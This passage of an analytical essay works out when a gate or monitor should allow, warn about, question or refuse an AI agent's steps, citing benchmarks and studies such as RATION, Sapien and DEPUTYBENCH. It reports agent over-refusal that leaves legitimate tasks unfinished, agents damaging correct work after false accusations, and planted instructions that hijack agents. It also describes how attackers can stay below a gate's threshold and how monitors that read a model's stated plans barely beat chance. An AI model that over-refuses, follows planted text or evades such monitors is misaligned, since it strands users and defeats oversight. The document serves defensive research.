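Uncertainty about these numbers is a reason to lower the threshold. The expected loss from allowing a step depends on the average of (1 − *d*)*H*, and a few very large values can raise that average a lot. If all nine cells are equally likely, the average is 13.7 and the threshold is about 0.07, far below the 0.5 in the middle of the table. So a company that can't narrow its estimates further should refuse the read. Errors in *p* are a separate problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule is no longer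 optimal when the probabilities are wrong.

### Cheaper responses make earlier intervention worthwhile

The gate described so far either allows a step or stops the run. A milder response does less harm when the run is benign, so it is worth using at a lower risk of a violation. Anthropic writes that a false positive "costs a single retry" in Claude Code's auto mode, where the agent continues after a refusal. Re-prompting the household robots likewise reduced the number of tasks they completed far less than halting them did.

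Suppose a warning costs 0.1 in a benign run and prevents half of the attempted violations, and the later check still covers the rest. The threshold for a warning is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5(1 − *d*)*H*).

With *H* = 20 and a 95% check, this is about 0.17, compared with 0.5 for stopping the run. At *p* = 0.25, the expected loss is 0.2 for warning the agent, 0.25 for allowing the read without a warning and 0.75 for refusing it. The gate should therefore return the call with a warning.

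An agent that can ask a person has a third choice besides acting and refusing. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns penalties to a robot's possible responses to an instruction. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If the robot could only obey or refuse, it should refuse once the probability that the instruction is unsafe exceeds 17%. If it can also ask, it should start asking at about 5% and refuse only above 60%. Because the penalty for asking is low, the robot should intervene at a lower probability but refuse outright less often.

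Derner tested the gate on written instructions with three small models, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, the gate's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods, but it needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one.

Asking helps only if the person examines the question. Derner sets the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction at 2, which allows for people who insist on it. That corresponds to a 10% chance that the robot then carries out the instruction. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the cost of asking would be about 17, and asking would not be the lowest-cost response at any level of risk. People may examine other kinds of questions more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

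The threshold also depends on the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a robot that has diagnosed a fault and can either attempt a repair or consult someone first. If the penalty for asking is 1, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has more than an 18% chance of being wrong. At a penalty of 6, this threshold rises to 76%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

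A gate can also require the agent to justify a step. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One gate blocked deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This reduced the damage by about 72%.

### RATION refuses some calls and holds others

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) describes a gate that combines firm refusals with a milder response. Before a run, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the task to a category with a list of permitted tools. The gate refuses any call that breaks one of these hard rules.

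The gate also counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the tokens used. Each count has a limit, set at the 95th percentile of past benign runs in the same category. When a run exceeds a limit, the gate holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that limit by half. These limits address harm that builds up through permitted actions. In one example, planted text in a log leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service down even though each restart is allowed.

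Each limit was set so that about one in twenty past benign runs exceeded it. Ending every run that exceeds a limit would therefore stop at least 5% of ordinary work, while a request to reconsider is much less disruptive.

On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 fields of work, RATION reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. The agent completed 80.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80.7% without a gate. Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks:

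| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also limits from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The hard rules provided most of the protection. The limits from past runs stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack. In the same comparison on part of DTap, these limits left the attack rate at 6.4% and slightly increased the number of completed tasks.

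Attack rates on AgentDyn stayed between 1.0% and 1.4% whether the limits were set at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile or the highest value in past runs, and there was no sign that the strictest setting interfered with ordinary work. This is to be expected when a false alarm does little harm. But a hold can't stop an agent that persists. With a limit of 10 restarts, the gate would hold the eleventh, then raise the limit to 15 and later to 22. Du and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could ask the user to confirm such calls instead.

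### When a refusal saves the task

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) reports a case where refusals increased the number of completed tasks. The case comes from the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the observed failures with GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

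Researchers added four simple gates that check the database before a change. One blocks the cancellation of a reservation that isn't eligible. When a gate blocks a step, it returns a reason so the agent can try something else. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs found nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single, smaller test. The gain came mostly from tasks where a gate had blocked a step.

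For these blocks, the cost of a refusal to the user's work was negative. A forbidden cancellation would have ruined the task as well as breaking the policy, and the refusal gave the agent another chance. The threshold formula assumes that a correct refusal only prevents harm. If it also saves work worth *G*, the threshold falls to

*C* / (*C* + *G* + (1 − *d*)*H*).

*C* is negative if a refusal improves a run that would have stayed within the policy anyway. SafePred's advice to an agent stuck on one button might do this. Elkan shows that always refusing is best if refusing a benign case costs less than allowing it.

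These savings depend on the gate being accurate. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, and it was the only gate whose removal reduced success. Of the 42 refusals by a gate for baggage changes, 40 blocked changes that the correct solution required. The other two were correct, a rate of 1/21, which is the break-even point when a violation does 20 times as much harm as a false block and nothing checks the agent later. Charging the wrong price for a bag is unlikely to do that much harm.

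Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on retail tasks, where the tools themselves reject many forbidden requests. This later check is nearly perfect, so by the formula an extra gate would prevent little. With the gates, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, and much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted.

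## What uncertainty about the agent's intent and next steps should change

The threshold formula uses one fact about the run, the probability *p* that the run ends in an attempted violation. For an office agent that has just read a customer record, *p* is 0.25. That number combines three unknowns.

Suppose a user writes, "Sort out this complaint and let the accountant know." It's unclear whether she means the company's accountant or the customer's. It's also unclear whether the agent is working on her task, on a misreading of it, or on an instruction that someone planted in the complaint. Even a person who knew the agent's aim couldn't be sure of its next steps, since a hijacked agent may run out of time and one working on her task may pick the wrong address.

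Anthropic lists four reasons why its coding agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, misjudge how much an action affects, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Auto mode blocks the action in all four cases, so it isn't obvious that the gate needs to distinguish between the causes.

### When only the average matters

Suppose 27% of the runs that read a record are misled, by a misreading or a planted instruction, and attempt a violation with probability 0.9. The other 73% are ordinary runs, with a probability of 0.01. Then

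*p* = 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.01 ≈ 0.25.

The remaining harm, *R*, is (1 − *d*)*H* in the threshold formula, and it equals 1 with the 95% check on outgoing messages. As before, the expected loss is *pR*, or 0.25, from allowing the read and 0.75 from refusing it. The gate should therefore allow the read, just as it should if every run had the same risk of 0.25. Uncertainty about intent is already part of *p*, so it is no reason to move the threshold of 0.5.

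This result holds only if a leak does the same harm whatever caused it. If leaks from misled runs went to criminals and did five times the harm, the expected harm from allowing the read would be about 1.22, and the gate should refuse. The result also requires harms to add up, so that a hundred leaks are a hundred times as bad as one. If one planted instruction could hijack hundreds of agents in an afternoon and ruin the company, the average harm would understate the danger.

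A language model that judges an agent's steps may let the costs of a mistake affect its probability estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely software patches were to fail their tests. They kept the evidence fixed and changed only the stated costs and the matching threshold, so that accepting a bad patch became ten times as costly as rejecting a good one. The stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, though not all in the same direction. Most of that movement was ordinary variation between repeated calls. The movement beyond that was 2.0 to 6.8 points, and for one model it could be chance. A Mistral model gave the printed threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where the monitor's evidence was reassuring.

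The researchers then applied the high-penalty threshold in code to the probabilities the models had given when penalties were equal. This lowered losses for all four models, and GPT-5.5's fell from 3.53 to 1.08 per pair of patches. Rejecting every patch would have produced a loss of 1.00, so the models were still no help at that penalty. Even so, a gate's designer should ask for the probability without mentioning penalties and have code compare it with the threshold.

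### What an answer is worth

The gate may be able to determine whether a run is misled before deciding. With *R* = 1, it would then refuse misled runs, at a loss of 0.1 each, and allow ordinary ones, at a loss of 0.01 each. The average loss would be 0.27 × 0.1 + 0.73 × 0.01, or about 0.034, compared with 0.25 without the information. A question that reveals whether the run is misled is therefore worth asking if asking it adds a loss of less than about 0.22.

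| Remaining harm *R* | Best decision without asking | Its cost | Cost if the kind of run is known | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | allow | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 1 | allow | 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.22 |
| 20 | refuse | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

In the top row, the gate should allow even a misled run because the later check stops nearly every violation. The question has no value there because its answer couldn't change the decision. In the bottom row, there is no later check, and the question is valuable because it would let the gate allow the ordinary runs it otherwise has to refuse.

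*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) builds this choice into an agent's decisions by treating information-gathering as an action with its own penalty. When a software test fails, for example, the system can rerun it or have a language model read the error log before deciding whether to withdraw the change. Under the formula, an error in *p* matters only if it moves *p* across a threshold, so the probabilities needn't be exact. Consistent with this, decisions computed from a language model's estimates in a simulated coding task were as good as decisions computed from the true probabilities, and better than those the model made directly.

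The figure of 0.22 assumes a reliable answer. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a person noticed misled runs at that rate, the question would be worth about 0.03.

Asking the user what she meant may work better than asking her for approval. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes a filter that turns a request into several candidate goals with confidence scores. For example, "Take care of this email" could mean summarising it or drafting a reply. The filter treats the request as ambiguous if the leading goal has a low score or a narrow lead, and it can also take into account whether the goal would commit the agent to sending or deleting something. The user can easily say which goal she meant, but her answer won't show whether a planted instruction has taken over the agent, so it resolves only one of the three unknowns.

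### The same request can be permitted or forbidden

Sometimes the missing fact is in the company's records. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) pair each suspicious office request with a legitimate version. In one pair, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the suspicious version and takes effect later in the legitimate one. In 115 of the 155 pairs that required at least a lookup, the user's messages were identical, so an agent could not distinguish the two requests by their wording.

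Zhao and Lin tested 12 models as agents, without a gate. The agents had to find out whether an action was permitted, as a gate's reviewer would.

| Model | Suspicious requests handled without harm | Legitimate twins completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% | 56.3% |
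| All 12 models | 88.0% | 90.4% | 79.1% |

GPT 6 Astra and Gemini 4 were almost equally safe, but GPT 6 Astra left nearly three times as many legitimate tasks unfinished, which a benchmark without the twins would not have shown.

In a follow-up with six models, Zhao and Lin removed the records that would have shown whether a restricted action was allowed. The agents then took the action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the records made clear that it was forbidden. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 such actions. In one of them, permission depended on how much data the company had already sent abroad. The agents sent the data in 26 of 36 runs when that total was missing, and in 2 of 18 when it showed that the transfer was forbidden. Without those four tasks, the gap shrinks to 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance.

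Zhao and Lin count every action without verifiable permission as an error, but in half of the runs with missing records, the hidden facts would have allowed the action. The score therefore depends on their choice of threshold, which requires proof of permission, as well as on what the agents did. When a total is missing, a gate should usually get it from whoever keeps it.

### How far a stated plan predicts the next steps

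Agents often state what they are about to do, and a gate can easily read that. How much weight the gate should give the statement depends on who wrote it and whether the agent has to follow it.

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 96 ambiguous requests to computer administrators' agents, such as a request to cancel "my stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. GPT-6.1-Terra proposed commands and a smaller model reviewed them. In one condition, the reviewer received only the user's words, a log of earlier calls and the command. In the other, it also received the agent's stated goal and a quotation from the user, which code had checked. The researchers then clarified one confusing term in the requests and repeated the test.

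| Requests | Reviewer receives the goal? | Runs that changed anything | Runs that changed a wrong object | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Original | yes | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Clarified | no | 58 | 25 | 32 |
| Clarified | yes | 37 | 18 | 19 |

On the original requests, the stated goal seemed to prevent most mistakes, partly because the agents did less. On the clarified requests, the goal mainly increased refusals, and about half of the runs that changed anything still changed a wrong object.

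A third arrangement made the plan binding. The planning model had no tools and could only describe a step in at most 100 words, and the smaller model wrote the command from that description. On the original requests, the plan had named all 56 objects that were later changed, whereas goals written alongside commands had named only 6 of 70. The plan predicted the next step because the system allowed no other. But 29 of the 96 clarified runs still changed a wrong object, which the plan had also named. A binding plan removes most of the uncertainty about the next step but leaves uncertainty about what the user wanted, because the smaller model had no way to check which jobs were hers.

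The quotation check was more useful against invented requests. In separate tests, the researchers added a sentence to the planner's copy of the user's message. Code rejected all 72 proposals that quoted that sentence, because the user had never written it.

An agent with a reason to mislead is a harder case. Wang and colleagues cite Factor(U,T), an experiment in which a monitor read only an untrusted model's breakdown of a coding task. That monitor scored 0.52 at distinguishing attacks from honest plans, where 0.5 is chance, while a monitor that read the finished code scored 0.96.

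A guilty plan is therefore much stronger evidence than an innocent one. Suppose the agent openly plans to email the record outside in 5% of misled runs and 0.1% of ordinary runs. A plan that mentions the email raises the probability that the run is misled from 27% to about 95%, while a plan that doesn't mention it lowers the probability only to 26%. Visible reasoning should be treated the same way.

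For similar reasons, Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the auto mode classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Adding those messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages too would have caught more of these actions, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer for Codex, too, offers no protection against a model that hides its aims behind harmless-looking requests, and they recommend monitoring the model's reasoning separately. Like a forecast, even an honest plan is less reliable for distant steps, because the agent may change it after the next tool result.

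### Pulling noisy scores towards the base rate

A risk score from a language model contains random error, and the highest scores are more likely than others to be too high. A gate should therefore correct each score before comparing it with the threshold. If the errors average zero and don't depend on the true risk, the best correction that follows a straight line is

corrected risk = *b* + *k*(score − *b*), where *k* = *V*/(*V* + *N*).

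Here *b* is the base rate, *V* is the variance of the true risk between runs and *N* is the variance of the error. The value of *k* ranges from 0 for a score that is only noise to 1 for a perfect score. When half of the variation is noise, *k* is 0.5, and with a base rate of 0.25, a score of 0.7 becomes about 0.48. That is just below the office agent's threshold of 0.5, so the gate should allow a step that it would have blocked using the raw score.

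The correction can also lead to more refusals. With no later check, the threshold is about 0.05, so the gate would allow a step based on its raw score of 0.01 but refuse it based on the corrected risk of 0.13. Noise in the estimate therefore moves every decision towards the one the gate would make from the base rate alone, whether that is to allow the step or refuse it.

Designers can learn the correction from past cases with known outcomes. Kudum and colleagues fitted one to their reviewers' scores and added the score of a separate monitor. When accepting a bad patch counted the same as rejecting a good one, the combined system accepted 58–68% of patches and had a lower loss than the corrected reviewers alone. When accepting a bad patch counted ten times as much, it accepted none, because half of the patches were bad and no score was reliable enough to bring the risk of accepting a bad one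 below 9%.

A guarantee about errors is stricter still. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested automatic decisions about what users' requests meant, using a threshold chosen to keep the error rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence. One model accepted 52.8% of the decisions, with an actual error rate of 0.9%. On a different set of decisions, it accepted only 8.3%.

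Calibration needs outcomes to check against, and Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that the user's intent never provides any. A log can be used to check whether an agent stayed under budget, but nobody can observe afterwards what the user had in mind, and a user who accepts a result may only be tolerating it. This is a good reason to calibrate on breaches of written rules, which a log records. Their argument is less convincing for simple ambiguities, since a user can say which accountant she meant.

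### An attacker who stays below the threshold

Past frequencies are also unreliable when someone can choose how a run looks. Suppose the office logs contain 300 runs that read a single record, 290 of them ordinary and 10 misled. About 4% of these runs attempted a violation, so a gate with a threshold of 0.05 allows them. An attacker who discovers this can plant instructions that request one record at a time. If 100 more misled runs read a single record, the true risk rises to about 25%, while the gate's estimate stays at 4% until someone notices and updates it.

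For this part of the problem, a gate's designer can consider what an attacker could achieve, regardless of how often attacks have happened. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated their gate this way in *Sapien*. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task. It reads no emails or web pages, so text planted there by an attacker can't influence the initial policy. If the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

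Sapien permits a call only if the steps so far could begin a sequence that the policy allows. This is close to the sound test, applied to a policy that a language model infers from the user's request. The gate doesn't need to predict what the agent will do, but it depends on how well that policy matches what the user meant.

The team assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and that every check by a language model on untrusted text would fail. They looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, the policies ruled out 65% of 212, twice as many as a list of permitted tools did. An attacker could still concentrate on the remaining attacks, so these figures don't estimate the share of attacks that would fail in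 practice. Most of those remaining depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement added to an email that the user had requested.

Under Sapien's policies, agents completed only 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. Most false blocks came from wrong guesses about data that the policy's author couldn't read. For instance, one policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, a permitted call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, because most of those refusals blocked the one action that the task needed.

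A vague request produces a broad policy. If an inbox contains emails from two Bobs and the user writes "reply to Bob", Sapien permits a reply to either, even if an attacker planted one of the emails. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify the request before writing the policy, but they haven't tested this.

### When the harm can't be undone and the probabilities can't be trusted

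Some people argue that a gate should stop averaging and use a worst-case rule if a mistake would be permanent and nobody can defend the probability estimate. This rule considers a range of probabilities and picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 0.02, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and *R* is 20. On the best estimate, the expected loss is 0.4 for allowing the step and 0.98 for refusing it, so the gate should allow it. In the worst case, the expected loss is 4 for allowing it and 1 for refusing it, so the gate should refuse it.

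The best argument for the rule is that a company can't learn from an error that ruins it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its models should behave, generally relies on judgement rather than fixed rules, but it makes exceptions where errors are severe, where judgement may be unreliable, and where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Auto mode has such rules. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

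The rule's weakness is that someone has to judge what the range should be. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the gate must refuse every step for which *R* exceeds *C*, however unlikely a violation is.

Refusals can be irreversible too. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that has paid a holding deposit on a flat when the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, and the user loses the flat and the deposit. A person could have negotiated or accepted the demand. Here *C* is large, so a worst-case rule no longer clearly favours refusing. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to attach a remedy to the permission, so that a refusal also triggers the recovery of whatever can still be recovered.

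They also argue that the confidence a gate requires should depend mainly on reversibility. POLAR, the reversibility gate by Kang and colleagues, shows the limits of relying on reversibility alone. The tested version, which didn't use POLAR's component for interpreting what the customer wanted, blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods 253 times with gpt-oss-120B as the agent.

Nobody labelled POLAR's 1,745 blocks as right or wrong, so its rate of false blocks is unknown. On airline tasks with a small model, a version that refused nearly every change improved the average score by 0.087, slightly more than the full version's 0.080, which raises doubts about the reversibility test. Kang and colleagues recommend that the gate ask for consent when the decision depends on what the user wants, though they have no reliable results for that version.

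### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's auto mode classifier treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user confirms it. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a gate that goes further. If it can't parse a language model's assessment of the user's intent, it records the request as high-risk and contrary to what the user wants.

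Tiffany and colleagues want to deny only calls that clearly fall outside the user's intent, and they accept wide permissions when a request is vague. Kamath and colleagues took a similar view when they rejected worst-case blocking. The best argument for this position is that there is always room for doubt, so doubt alone can't justify a refusal, whereas another person can check a proof that no permitted continuation is left.

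OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a middle course, in which the reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself but approves high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

Uncertainty alone supports neither side. Anthropic's position follows when allowing an unwanted step would do much more harm than refusing a wanted one, and it is strongest when a refusal only leads to a question. Suppose a needless question does 0.05 units of harm and losing the shared branches does 5. The gate should then send the user a question whenever the chance that she didn't mean to include those branches exceeds about 1%, even though she probably did. If the question would go unanswered and the task would fail, a needless refusal could do 1 unit of harm, and the threshold would rise to about 17%.

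Sound blocking, which requires proof that every continuation violates the policy, makes sense when a later check is reliable and late stops are harmless. It can also make sense when a score carries no information. The estimated probability of a violation then equals the base rate in every run, so if the base rate is below the threshold, the gate should never refuse because of the score. After the office agent reads a record, the base rate is 0.25. With the check on outgoing messages, the threshold is 0.5, so a gate with an uninformative score should allow every read. Without the check, the threshold is 0.05, so the same gate should refuse every read.
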